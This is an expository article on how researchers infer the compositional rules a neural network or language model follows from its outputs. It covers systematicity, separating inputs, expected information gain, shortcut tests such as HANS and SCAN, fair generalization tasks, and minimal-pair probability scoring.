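# Inferring a neural network's compositional rules from its input-output behaviour

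## Compositional rules and what an outside observer can see

People can understand "not good" without having memorised the phrase, and can form the plural of a noun they have just learned, by combining parts according to a rule. Neural networks trained on text also give sensible outputs for such combinations, but nobody writes the rules into them. Training sets the network's internal numbers, and researchers have to find out afterwards how the network combines parts. They can study those numbers directly, or they can choose inputs, record the outputs and infer the rule. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have all developed methods for the second approach, which is often the only one available to people outside the company that made the network.

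A compositional rule determines the output for a complex expression from its parts and the way they combine. Suppose a network scores short phrases by how favourable they are, from −5 to +5, and gives "good" +3. One possible rule for "not" flips the sign, which puts "not good" at −3. Another moves the score four points towards the opposite end of the scale, which puts "not good" at −1. Both rules also apply to phrases the network has never been given, and their results can differ widely. If "excellent" scores +5, "not excellent" scores −5 under the first rule and +1 under the second.

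The English plural combines a noun and an ending, and the output is a word form instead of a score. The spoken ending is an "s" sound in "cats", a "z" sound in "dogs" and an extra syllable in "buses", depending on the noun's last sound. A rule based on last sounds can be applied to any noun, including invented ones (nonce words), but it doesn't produce irregular plurals such as "mice".

*Compositionality*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that the idea of compositionality leaves open what counts as a part. An analyst can treat "sleeps" as a single unit or split it into "sleep" plus present tense, and can treat a frozen expression like "a lot of" as one unit.

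### The general principle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the standard principle: the structure of a complex expression, together with the meanings of its constituents, determines the meaning of the whole. The logician Richard Montague turned this into a mathematical condition in 1970. Write *m* for the assignment of meanings, and *F* for a way of building a complex expression out of simpler ones, *e*₁ to *e*ₖ. The language is compositional if, for every such *F*, there is an operation *G* on meanings for which

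$$m(F(e_1,\ldots,e_k)) = G(m(e_1),\ldots,m(e_k)).$$

Building the expression and then looking up its meaning (the left side) must give the same result as looking up the meanings of the parts and then combining them (the right side). Mathematicians call an *m* with this property a homomorphism, a map that preserves structure. In the scoring example, *F* puts "not" in front of a word, *m* is the score and *G* is the flip, so *m*("not good") = *G*(*m*("good")) = *G*(+3) = −3.

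*G* takes only the meanings of the parts, so replacing one part with a synonym can't change the meaning of the whole. An observer can check whether a network behaves this way. Suppose "good" and "fine" both score +3, but "not good" scores −3 and "not fine" scores −1. Then no *G* defined on scores fits the network. The network could still have a compositional rule, because it may track some difference between the two words that a single score leaves out.

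Passing the check doesn't prove much either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Zoltán Szabó's example of Crypto-English, a language that matches English except that "Elephants are grey" and "Julius Caesar conquered Gaul" have swapped meanings. Crypto-English satisfies the formula because it contains no two sentences with the same structure and synonymous parts but different meanings. Yet nobody would call it compositional in spirit. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that the principle can become trivial without a stated theory of syntax and meaning. Learning that some *G* exists for a network is therefore not very informative. It is more useful to ask which *G* it is, and investigators usually start with a short list of candidate rules, such as flipping and shifting,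 written in advance.

### Networks and language models

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Large networks have billions of these weights. Each unit adds up what arrives along its connections and passes on a number, called its activation, that depends on the sum. Training gradually adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. It also involves chance, usually in the starting weights and the order of the examples, and a number called the random seed fixes these chance choices. Two networks with the same design and data but different seeds end up with different weights, and sometimes behave differently on unusual inputs.

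A language model is a network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. For each possible next token, it computes a logit, a score that can be any number. It converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If there are only two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. The string probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. For "The moons emerge", if each word is one token, that is the probability of "The", times the probability of "moons" after "The", times the probability of "emerge" after "The moons".

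Fine-tuning means training a finished network further, usually on a much smaller set of new examples.

### Function and procedure

We can ask which function a network computes when it combines parts, meaning which output goes with each input, and which procedure it uses to compute that function. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates the idea of a function with the task of sorting a list of names. One program can sort by repeatedly picking out the alphabetically earliest name left. Another can split the list in half, sort the halves and merge them. The two programs always return the same list, so they compute the same function by different procedures.

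The distinction goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 separated a "computational" level of analysis from an "algorithmic" one, with physical implementation as a third level below them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to language models. Marr's computational level is a little broader than "function" as used here, since it also includes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it.

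A network's outputs are direct evidence about its function but only indirect evidence about its procedure. A network that scores "not good" at −3 might flip the sign of the score for "good" or look the phrase up in a stored list, and if the list is long enough, both procedures give the same outputs. Errors can still be evidence against a procedure. Ku and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by McCoy and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list. Its accuracy was 97% when the right answer was 30 but 17% when it was 29, probably because the number 30 is more common in ordinary text. A procedure that goes through the list adding one per letter should not be so much more accurate for 30 than for 29. GPT-4 was therefore not simply running that procedure from start to finish, though we can't tell from the accuracy figures what it did instead.

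Linguists faced this problem long before there were neural networks to test. A fieldworker describing an unwritten language can't inspect the grammar in a speaker's head, so she makes up sentences and asks whether they are acceptable. The pattern of answers can reveal structure that no speaker could have described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an English example. The words "the book fell" occur in a row in both "the boy believed the book fell" and "the boy who put the note in the book fell". Moving them to the front of the first sentence gives "the book fell, the boy believed", which is acceptable. Doing the same to the second gives "the book fell, the boy who put the note in", which isn't. This is some evidence that the three words form a unit in the first sentence but not in the second.

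Psychologists who test children also have to infer abilities from behaviour, and they have learned to be wary of two mistakes. The first is to conclude that a child who fails a task lacks the ability, when the child may be distracted or bored. Vegner and colleagues mention the long argument over when infants grasp that a hidden object still exists, which continues because nobody has found quite the right test. The second is to conclude that a subject who passes has the ability. Researchers once used a matching task as evidence that certain animals could reason about "same" and "different". An animal shown two red shapes, for example, had to choose two blue shapes over a red one and a blue one. Later experiments found that some animals solved the task by responding to how varied the items in a display were, without grasping the relation. Anyone who tests a network can make both mistakes, but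 networks are easier to test in some respects, because they don't get tired and an experimenter with the training data can train more of them.

### Three grades of access

An observer has black-box access when they can give a network inputs and see its outputs, but can't see its weights or activations. Ku and colleagues note that outsiders can learn about many leading systems only from their behaviour. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that safety evaluators hired to test such systems are often in the same position, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that whatever access they get depends on the developer's discretion. Some black-box observers see more of a network's output than others, which makes a large difference to what they can infer.

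At the lowest grade, the observer sees only labels, such as "positive" or "negative", "acceptable" or "unacceptable", or a written-out plural. Labels show where a network makes mistakes, and the pattern of mistakes is sometimes enough to reject a rule. But they don't show the size of the score behind them. A label can distinguish flipping from shifting on "not excellent", where the two rules give scores on opposite sides of zero, but not on "not good", which both rules make negative. If the network draws its answers at random according to its probabilities, the observer can also estimate those probabilities by repeating a question and counting the answers, but this takes many repetitions. Estimating a probability near one half with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500, and an answer with a probability of one in ten thousand will most likely not appear in a thousand tries.

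Graded scores, meaning logits or probabilities, supply the same information in one query. The observer sees −3 or −1 instead of only "negative", and how close the network came to a different answer. These scores need careful handling because a string's probability reflects everything that makes a sentence likely, including how often people write about its subject. People mostly write about one moon, and Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) found in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, gave the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge".

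Commercial providers often withhold token probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese version of its guide to using its models through OpenAI's software, lists the field for them as always empty. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message returned when they are requested from reasoning models in the GPT-5 series. Researchers who need these probabilities therefore tend to use networks with publicly downloadable weights or small networks they have trained themselves.

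The highest level of outside access is permission to train the network further and watch how it learns. The speed of learning can reveal something that finished behaviour doesn't. Ten nouns and ten verbs make a thousand sentences of the form noun, verb, noun. A learner that picks up words and a way of combining them has only twenty words to master, while one that treats each sentence as a separate item has to learn all thousand. In general, according to Vegner and colleagues, the data a systematic learner needs should grow in proportion to the number of concepts, and the data an unsystematic one needs should grow exponentially, provided the grammar allows every combination. But fine-tuning changes the network, so the observer has to infer what the original was like from the altered version.

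Not everyone counts fine-tuning as black-box access. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on one's own data as "grey-box" access, along with logits and probabilities, and *Frontier AI Auditing* puts custom fine-tuning in a separate "outside-the-box" category. For inferring rules, these labels matter less than the observer's continued inability to see weights or activations. This kind of access is becoming harder to get for commercial models. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026 to organisations that hadn't used it before, and from January 6, 2027 existing users won't be able to start new training jobs.

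### Systematicity

Much of the interest in whether neural networks combine parts by rule goes back to *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. Their main argument rests on what they called systematicity, meaning that the ability to handle some combinations of parts brings the ability to handle related ones. Any native speaker of English who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might be able to say only one of these, because you can learn any page of a phrase book without the others. Vocabulary is like a phrase book in this respect, since a person can know "cat" and never have heard of a "deciduous conifer".

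They explained this by saying that sentences are made of parts that recur in different arrangements. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and English allows sentences of the form noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, then anyone who knows the pattern can form both "John loves the girl" and "The girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the argument to thought. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so mental representations must also have parts that can be recombined. In their view, connectionist networks had no such representations, though they allowed that a network might serve as the hardware for a system of structured symbols.

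This argument infers a procedure from a function, so it depends on there being no other good explanation of the behaviour. That is hard to guarantee for any particular test. In the SCAN test, for instance, networks translate commands like "look twice and jump" into sequences of actions. Vegner and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Bastings and colleagues arguing that simple modelling tricks, without structured representations, are enough to do well on it. Vegner and colleagues also complain that many later studies claim to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn but measure only whether behaviour is systematic.

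Robert Hadley's *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (1992) distinguishes three degrees of systematicity, according to how far a test sentence departs from the training sentences. Hadley refined the scheme in 1994. A weakly systematic network handles new combinations of familiar words, as long as each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. After training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can process "Mary loves John". A quasi-systematic network can also process sentences inside sentences, such as "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", but only if training included a simple sentence with "Tom" as the object, such as "Jane saw Tom".

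A strongly systematic network can handle a word in a position where it has never occurred. Hadley gives the example of a girl at the zoo whose mother points and says "this is an otter". Soon afterwards the girl says "this otter is chasing the other one", although she has never heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence. The 1994 version of strong systematicity also requires success with embedded sentences, so she would have to manage "Mummy knows that the otter is chasing the other one".

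Hadley used the scale to reassess a network that had seemed a good answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. St. John and McClelland, who built it, had generated all 2,000 sentences that a small artificial version of English allowed, trained the network on 1,750 chosen at random and tested it on the other 250. It got 97% of those right. But each of the ten nouns fills any given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. Training would have missed a noun in some position only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 held back, which is very unlikely under random selection. The network had therefore almost certainly been trained on every word in every position, so its score was evidence only of weak systematicity.

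That calculation needed the training data, which outsiders don't have for a large commercial model. Vegner and colleagues conclude that researchers may only be able to claim strong systematicity for networks they train themselves. Nonce words partly solve this problem for an outside observer, because a newly coined word won't have appeared in the training text.

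## Choosing inputs on which candidate rules disagree

To tell candidate rules apart, an investigator needs separating inputs, for which at least two of the rules predict different outputs. Before querying the network, the investigator works out what each rule predicts for a range of inputs and keeps those on which the predictions differ. They then build several versions of each input, similar in length, word frequency and choice of words, so that these factors can't explain a difference in output. Finally, they run the network on every version and count how often each rule predicted the network's output.

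### Four rules for "not"

A sentiment classifier is a network that labels text as positive (+) or negative (−). An observer who sees only the labels wants to know how the network handles the word "not". One candidate rule ignores the word. Another reverses the label once if "not" occurs anywhere in the text, and a third reverses it once for every "not". The fourth, which is closest to standard English, reverses only the scope of "not", the part of the sentence that it applies to. The table gives the rules' predictions for three items.

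| Candidate rule | A: "not good" | B: "not not good" | C: "it was not long, and it was good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: ignore "not" | + | + | + |
| R2: reverse once if any "not" occurs | − | − | − |
| R3: reverse once per "not" | − | + | − |
| R4: reverse only what is in scope | − | + | + |

Under R3 and R4, the second "not" in item B cancels the first. In item C, "not" applies only to "long", so R4 leaves "good" unchanged, while R2 and R3 reverse the label of the whole sentence.

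Each item has only two possible answers, so no single item can distinguish all four rules. No fixed pair of these items can either, even though two items have four possible pairs of answers. A and B leave R3 and R4 tied, A and C leave R2 and R3 tied, and B and C leave R1 and R4 tied. An observer who has to choose the items in advance therefore needs all three.

An observer who sees the first item's label before choosing the second needs only two items. They start with C. If the label is positive, R1 and R4 remain, and A separates them. If it is negative, R2 and R3 remain, and B separates them.

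### Expected information gain

C is the best opening item because it splits the four rules evenly. Starting with A would leave three rules in play if the label came out negative, and one more two-way answer can't separate three rules. Expected information gain turns this comparison into a number. It starts from the observer's uncertainty about the rule *R*, measured as entropy:

$$H(R) = -\sum_r p(r)\log_2 p(r).$$

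The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. Four equally likely rules give 2 bits. The expected information gain of an input *x* is the present entropy minus the average entropy that will remain after the answer *y*:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H(R) - \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,H(R\mid x,y).$$

Either label for item C leaves two of the four equally likely rules, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the gain is 1 bit. Item A has a one-in-four chance of a positive label, which would leave one rule and no uncertainty, and a three-in-four chance of a negative label, which would leave three rules and about 1.58 bits. On average 1.19 bits remain, so the gain is 0.81 bits. Item B also splits the rules one against three, so its gain is the same.

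The measure goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956, according to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026). In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) explain that choosing inputs one at a time usually works better than fixing them all beforehand, because each choice can use the answers so far. They also explain that the gain can be hard to compute when outcomes vary continuously. With two labels and four rules, computing it takes a few lines of arithmetic.

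Real networks seldom follow a simple rule without exception. Suppose the network's label departs from its rule on 10% of items. C then has a 0.9 probability of a positive label under R1 and R4, and 0.1 under R2 and R3. To update, the observer multiplies each rule's probability by the probability of the observed label under that rule, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If C comes out positive and A negative, R4 is nine times as likely as each of the other three rules, so its probability is only 75%. A total of three items like C and three like A, all with the labels R4 predicts, would raise that to 99.6%. The network's exceptions to its rule also lower the expected information gain from a first query, from 1 bit to 0.53 for C and from 0.81 to 0.41 for A.

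These figures assume that the errors are independent. Repeating an input adds nothing if the network always gives the same output for it, so the observer needs new items such as "not great" and "not pleasant". But a network that gets one of these wrong may well get the others wrong for the same reason, which would make six agreeing answers weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

Another drawback of the two-query shortcut is that no outcome could show that the whole list is wrong, because each of the four possible outcomes matches exactly one rule on it. In some dialects of English, "I didn't see nothing" means that the speaker saw nothing, because two negatives count as one. A network that treated "not" this way and also respected its scope would label A negative, B negative and C positive. Its answers on C and A alone would be the same as R4's. The three items together have eight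 possible patterns of answers, of which only four match a candidate, so running the third item could show that every listed rule is wrong. The formula does not count this benefit, because it assumes that one of the listed rules is correct. Rainforth and colleagues make the general point that the method is only as good as the investigator's model of how the data arise.

### Ruling out other explanations

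The three items differ in more than the position and number of "not"s. Item B contains a word sequence that is rare in ordinary text, and item C has eight words where item A has two. If the network labels B negative, it may be following R2, or it may label unusual phrases negative in general. "Very very good" is a useful comparison because it has the same length as B and a similar repetition. The observer also has to check that the network labels "it was long, and it was good" positive, because the predictions for C depend on it.

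Every item needs a matching version with "bad" in place of "good". R2, R3 and R4 all predict a positive label for "not bad". A network that treats "not" as another unpleasant word, like "awful", could label both "not good" and "not bad" negative. If the test included only the "good" versions, this network would look like one that reverses labels.

Word frequency can distort the results of even careful experiments. English speakers accept "When do you wanna laugh?" but reject "Who do you wanna laugh?" as a way of asking who should laugh. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested whether small language models assigned a higher probability to the acceptable sentence in such pairs. Models trained on 10 million words, mostly transcribed speech, did so 78% of the time. Models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text did so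 26% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The likely reason is that "wanna" is rare in Wikipedia, occurring in 0.011% of the sentences in the largest sample they used. To limit such effects elsewhere, Yang and colleagues chose test words that were common in both kinds of text.

Using one sentence pattern throughout can hide the difference between rules, even if it seems to keep items comparable. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a set in which every sentence has the form "The SUBJECT VERBED the OBJECT". The subject is always the second word, so the data can't distinguish a rule about subjects from a rule about second words. The "not" items have the same weakness. A rule that each "not" reverses any opinion word among the next three words makes the same predictions as R4 for A, B and C. "It was not, as far as I could tell, good"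 separates the two rules, because "good" is in the scope of "not" but is the seventh word after it.

### Training data that fit two rules

If investigators can train the network themselves, they can also use training data that fit two rules equally well and then test the network on inputs where the rules disagree. The outputs show which rule the network extends to new cases, and researchers call this the rule it "prefers".

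The design comes from an argument about how children learn grammar. English speakers turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb (such as "does" or "can") to the front, so "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?" A child could conclude that the first auxiliary moves, or that the main clause's auxiliary moves. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish these rules, yet all learn the second, so they must be born preferring rules based on sentence structure.

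In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) gave neural networks the same problem. In every training question, the first auxiliary was also the main one. The test sentences had an extra clause inside the subject, as in "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", and moving the first gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" The training data included statements of this shape, but only in a second task, where the networks had to copy them unchanged.

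McCoy and colleagues left out test sentences in which the two auxiliaries were the same word, because both rules would then give the same first word. They also left out sentences in which one auxiliary was singular and the other plural, because a network could then choose the correct one by matching it to the subject in number. They scored only the first word of each question because the networks often garbled the rest. For most network designs, over 98% of the first words were one of the two auxiliaries, so a first word that didn't fit one rule nearly always fit the other.

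McCoy and colleagues trained 100 networks of each design. Most designs moved the first auxiliary, but two that read a sentence one word at a time mostly moved the main one, with median scores of 78% and 64%. To test whether these two had picked up sentence structure in general, the researchers tried a second task, changing past tense to present. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", a rule that follows structure gives "swims", to agree with "zebra", while a rule that uses the nearest noun gives "swim". Both designs used the nearest noun almost every time, so their preference for the main auxiliary didn't come from a general preference for structure. Only one design followed structure in both tasks, scoring 99% and 94%. Its builders had given it the correct grammatical analysis of each sentence and arranged its connections to match.

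McCoy and colleagues also trained networks on data that fit only one of the two rules. Both the ordinary sequential network and the tree-structured one learned whichever rule the data fit. So the sequential network selects the first auxiliary because of how it generalizes from ambiguous data, not because it can't learn the other rule.

Scoring only the first word can be misleading. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, ran the question test on transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. An ordinary transformer's first words fitted the main-auxiliary rule better, but its complete outputs fitted the first-auxiliary rule better. DuSell and Cotterell therefore scored both partial and complete outputs against each rule. The scores for the two rules needn't add up to 100%, because an output can match neither. The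 best transformer had an added stack, a memory that helps to keep track of unfinished phrases, and produced the whole question correctly 32% of the time on average, whereas earlier work had typically found 0%. On a version of the tense task, however, all the transformers' outputs still fitted the nearest-noun rule better.

DuSell and Cotterell also found a flaw in an older German test meant to distinguish "move the object" from "move the second noun phrase". In training, the second noun phrase was always a direct object, with the case endings German gives objects. In the test sentences, it followed a preposition and had different endings. A network could avoid moving it just because it looked unfamiliar, and still be scored as following the structural rule. DuSell and Cotterell dropped the test from their main results.

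Fine-tuning on ambiguous data also works, so some outsiders can use the method. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues did this with versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, in *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020). In one of their 20 tasks, every training sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 had neither. A network could learn to use either the grammatical feature (the verb ending) or the superficial one (the word "the"). Each test sentence had only one of the two features, and the test sentences followed new patterns so that the network couldn't rely on recognising familiar ones. A score of 1 meant that the network's labels always followed the grammatical feature, and −1 meant that they always followed the superficial one.

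A network that can't detect main verbs has to rely on "the", so Warstadt and colleagues first checked, on separate, unambiguous tasks, that each network could learn each feature by itself. Networks pretrained on little text could often learn the grammatical features, but they still used the superficial ones when both fit the training data. Only the version pretrained on about 30 billion words used the grammatical features with some regularity. Warstadt and colleagues also tried replacing between 0.1% and 1% of the training sentences with unambiguous ones. In general, the more text a network had been pretrained on, the fewer of these it needed. The number needed measures the strength of a network's preference, even among networks that all use the superficial feature when the training data are fully ambiguous.

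### Shortcuts and random seeds

Separating inputs are just as useful when the training data is ambiguous by accident. In natural language inference, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks relied on shortcuts that work for most examples. The simplest is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor", which doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". Another is to assume that a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words. A network using this shortcut would wrongly conclude from "The doctor near the actor danced" that the actor danced. A third is to assume that a sentence implies any complete grammatical unit within it, which would lead a network to wrongly conclude from "If the artist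 slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

For each shortcut, the HANS test set contains items where the shortcut gives the right answer and items where it gives the wrong one. A network that uses a shortcut answers "yes" to both, so it does very well on the first kind and very badly on the second. A network that was simply bad at the task would do poorly on both. After fine-tuning on MNLI, a standard collection of inference examples, Google's 2018 language model BERT did very poorly on HANS, which suggests that it had adopted the shortcuts.

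Later work found that BERT could generalize differently from one fine-tuning run to the next. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned it 100 times on MNLI, changing only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. On ordinary MNLI items, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS items that swap subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0% to 66%.

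*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 networks. If each setting of the weights is a position in a landscape and training error is the height there, the networks that did better on HANS lay in one valley and those that relied on shared words lay in another. An observer could not have guessed this from the ordinary test scores. Because networks of the same design can differ in this way, results from one trained network apply only to that network, and a claim about the design needs many training runs. The sequential networks of McCoy, Frank and Linzen also varied, with one design's scores on the question test ranging from 17% to 90% depending only on the seed.

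### Recent work on sentence structure

Current commercial models handle the classic constructions well. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on all nine kinds of sentence pair in the test by Yang and colleagues, including question formation. But its training text almost certainly contained many sentences on which the candidate rules disagree. The scores are therefore evidence about the function it computes, but they don't show which rule it would have learned from ambiguous data. Researchers still train small networks to find that out.

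Yang and colleagues trained their models on 10 to 50 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of five, after removing sentences that directly supported the structural rules. Besides questions and "wanna", they tested which noun "herself" can refer to and which parts of a sentence a question word can come from. Transformers did better than chance on all four tests after only 10 million words. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers can extract structure from indirect evidence.

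They also trained a baseline that only counts sequences of up to five words and cannot represent sentence structure, and its scores weaken part of that conclusion. Trained on 10 million words, it scored 61% on questions, against 56% for the transformer, and both scored about 77% or 78% on "wanna". Scoring above chance on these two constructions is therefore poor evidence of a structural rule. The evidence is stronger for "herself", where the transformer scored 65% and the counting model 43% after training on 50 million words, and for the origin of question words, where they scored 72% and 61%.

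The indirect evidence can be quite specific. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) used the question task again and varied only the statements that the network had to copy. Some had a clause interrupting the main clause, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", while others had the extra clause at the end. All 50 networks trained without interrupted statements failed to learn the main-auxiliary rule. Networks that copied only interrupted statements strongly favoured it, even though they had never seen one turned into a question.

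With mixtures of the two kinds of statement, some runs settled on the main-auxiliary rule and scored 100% on the separating items, while others settled on the first-auxiliary rule and scored 0%. The rest swung between high and low scores during training, though their accuracy on ordinary items stayed perfect. An observer who tested one of these unstable runs at a single point in training and assumed a 10% error rate could wrongly conclude that the network followed one rule with occasional errors, when it had never settled on either.

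A network that has learned a structural rule in one language might apply it to another. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a first language and then on English. They removed the English sentences that would show whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun, and compared models whose first-language text did or didn't include such evidence. When the "first language" was also English, the evidence raised accuracy on the main English test from 56.0% to 61.5%. The gain was only 1.7 points with German, 1.0 with Russian and 0.5 with Japanese. On a second, smaller test, German evidence lowered the score. When the researchers numbered the tokens so that the two stages of training shared no vocabulary, transfer failed even from English to English. The models seem to have learned agreement between particular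 words more than a general rule about sentences.

### When a test is fair

A network trained only on ambiguous questions makes no mistake if it moves the first auxiliary, because nothing in its data ruled that out. Testing it shows which rule it tends to learn when the data allow more than one. To test whether a network can combine parts correctly, the experimenter has to provide training data that determine which rule is correct.

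Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) made this requirement precise in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They treat a complex expression as a tree, with a function at each point where parts combine. Training is fair if a learner that only memorises a table of inputs and outputs for each function would get every test item right. The training data meets this standard if it includes every function with every input it can receive.

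Their small example uses the truth values T (true) and F (false). The symbol ¬ reverses a truth value, ε leaves it unchanged, and ⇒ means "if … then", which is false only when the first part is true and the second is false. The network trains on four expressions and must evaluate four others.

| Training | Test |
|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | T ⇒ ¬T |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T ⇒ εT |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F ⇒ ¬F |
| F ⇒ εT | F ⇒ εF |

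The training expressions include ¬ and ε with both truth values. They also include ⇒ with all four combinations, because ¬F amounts to T and ¬T to F. None of the test expressions appears in training, but the training expressions determine the answer to each. If F ⇒ ¬T were missing, ¬ would occur only before F, and a rule that ¬ always gives T would fit the data. A network that then labelled T ⇒ ¬T true would be following a rule consistent with its training. Some earlier tests had this defect. According to Geiger and colleagues, one excluded from training every example of the kind of inference it tested.

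They then built a fair test from sentences with "every", "some", "no" and "not", and trained networks on 500,000 sentence pairs. Four standard designs of the time scored between 47% and 54%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels. Two designs that combined the paired sentences step by step scored 80% and 90%. The data contained the information needed for the task, so the standard designs' failure is evidence about the designs. The test was fair only if the networks also received the right answers for the shorter phrases inside each pair. Every design failed without those answers, but that version of the test was unfair by Geiger and colleagues' own definition.

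A fair test can still be too easy. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced the SCAN test in 2018. It contains 20,910 commands, such as "jump thrice and turn left twice", for which the correct output is JUMP JUMP JUMP LTURN LTURN. Networks score close to 100% when the commands are split randomly between training and test. But Vegner and colleagues point out that even if training contains only 2% of the commands, the network will have seen each test command that has no conjunction about eight times, either by itself or as part of longer commands.

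In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) tested how little a network needs to do well on SCAN, a task of translating commands into actions. They cut the connections that tell the network which actions it has already produced, leaving it able to translate the command piece by piece from left to right. These reduced networks still scored 100% on the random split. On a harder split, which held back longer commands containing "turn left", they scored 92% and 91%, while the intact versions scored 81% and 59%. Bastings and colleagues then reversed the task, so that networks had to produce a command from a series of actions. The reduced networks fell to 61% and 51% on the random split, while the intact ones stayed at 99.8%. In its original direction, SCAN had contained no items that could separate the simple strategy from a more capable one.

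In SCAN's best-known split, "jump" appears only by itself in the training data and then in longer commands in the test data. Bastings and colleagues found that no network they tested got more than 13% of these longer commands right. They note that nothing in the training data showed that "jump" was a verb like "walk". The split is also unfair by Geiger and colleagues' standard, since the table-memorising learner would never have seen "twice" applied to "jump". Failure on this split is therefore weak evidence about whether a network can combine parts. Success would have been more interesting, because people who know "walk twice" have no trouble with "jump twice". After Bastings and colleagues added 32 longer commands with "jump" to the training data, the networks got almost everything right.

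A network can also fail a test because of the format required for its answers. In COGS, a dataset from 2020, networks translate English sentences into logical formulas, and early results on unfamiliar sentence structures were poor. Vegner and colleagues describe a 2023 revision by Wu and colleagues that removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and changed the variable numbering, without changing any formula's meaning. The same networks then did much better on the unfamiliar structures.

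## Reading the answer: probabilities, forced choices and self-reports

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a language model has a rule that "every child" takes a singular verb. They can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", ask it which sentence is better, ask it about each sentence separately, or ask it to state its rule. These methods can give different results for the same model and sentences, so the inferred rule depends partly on which method the observer uses.

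### Scoring a minimal pair

The most direct method uses string probability. If a minimal pair consists of a good sentence and a bad one, and *C* is the text that comes before them, the model gets the pair right when

$$\log P(s_{\text{good}}\mid C) > \log P(s_{\text{bad}}\mid C).$$

String probability also depends on the subject matter, as the "moons" example showed. Hu and colleagues explain why the comparison can still reveal grammatical knowledge. In their account, a writer starts with a message *m* and puts it into words, either correctly (*g* = 1) or with an error (*g* = 0):

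$$P(s) = \sum_{m,g} P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m).$$

Suppose each further error has a small probability ε, and there are *K* equally likely errors. If the message has probability *P*(*m*), the correct sentence has a probability of about (1 − ε)*P*(*m*), and the version with one particular error has a probability of about (1 − ε)ε*P*(*m*)/*K*. Dividing the first by the second gives *K*/ε, which depends only on the error because the probability of the message cancels out.

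This works only if the two sentences express nearly the same message. Even a model that has a rule for "herself" may give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because "he" is far more common than "Cordelia". For the same reason, a model can represent grammar without a single probability cut-off that separates all grammatical sentences from all ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues predicted the lack of a cut-off from their account and confirmed it on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Some critics had treated it as a sign that models don't represent grammar.

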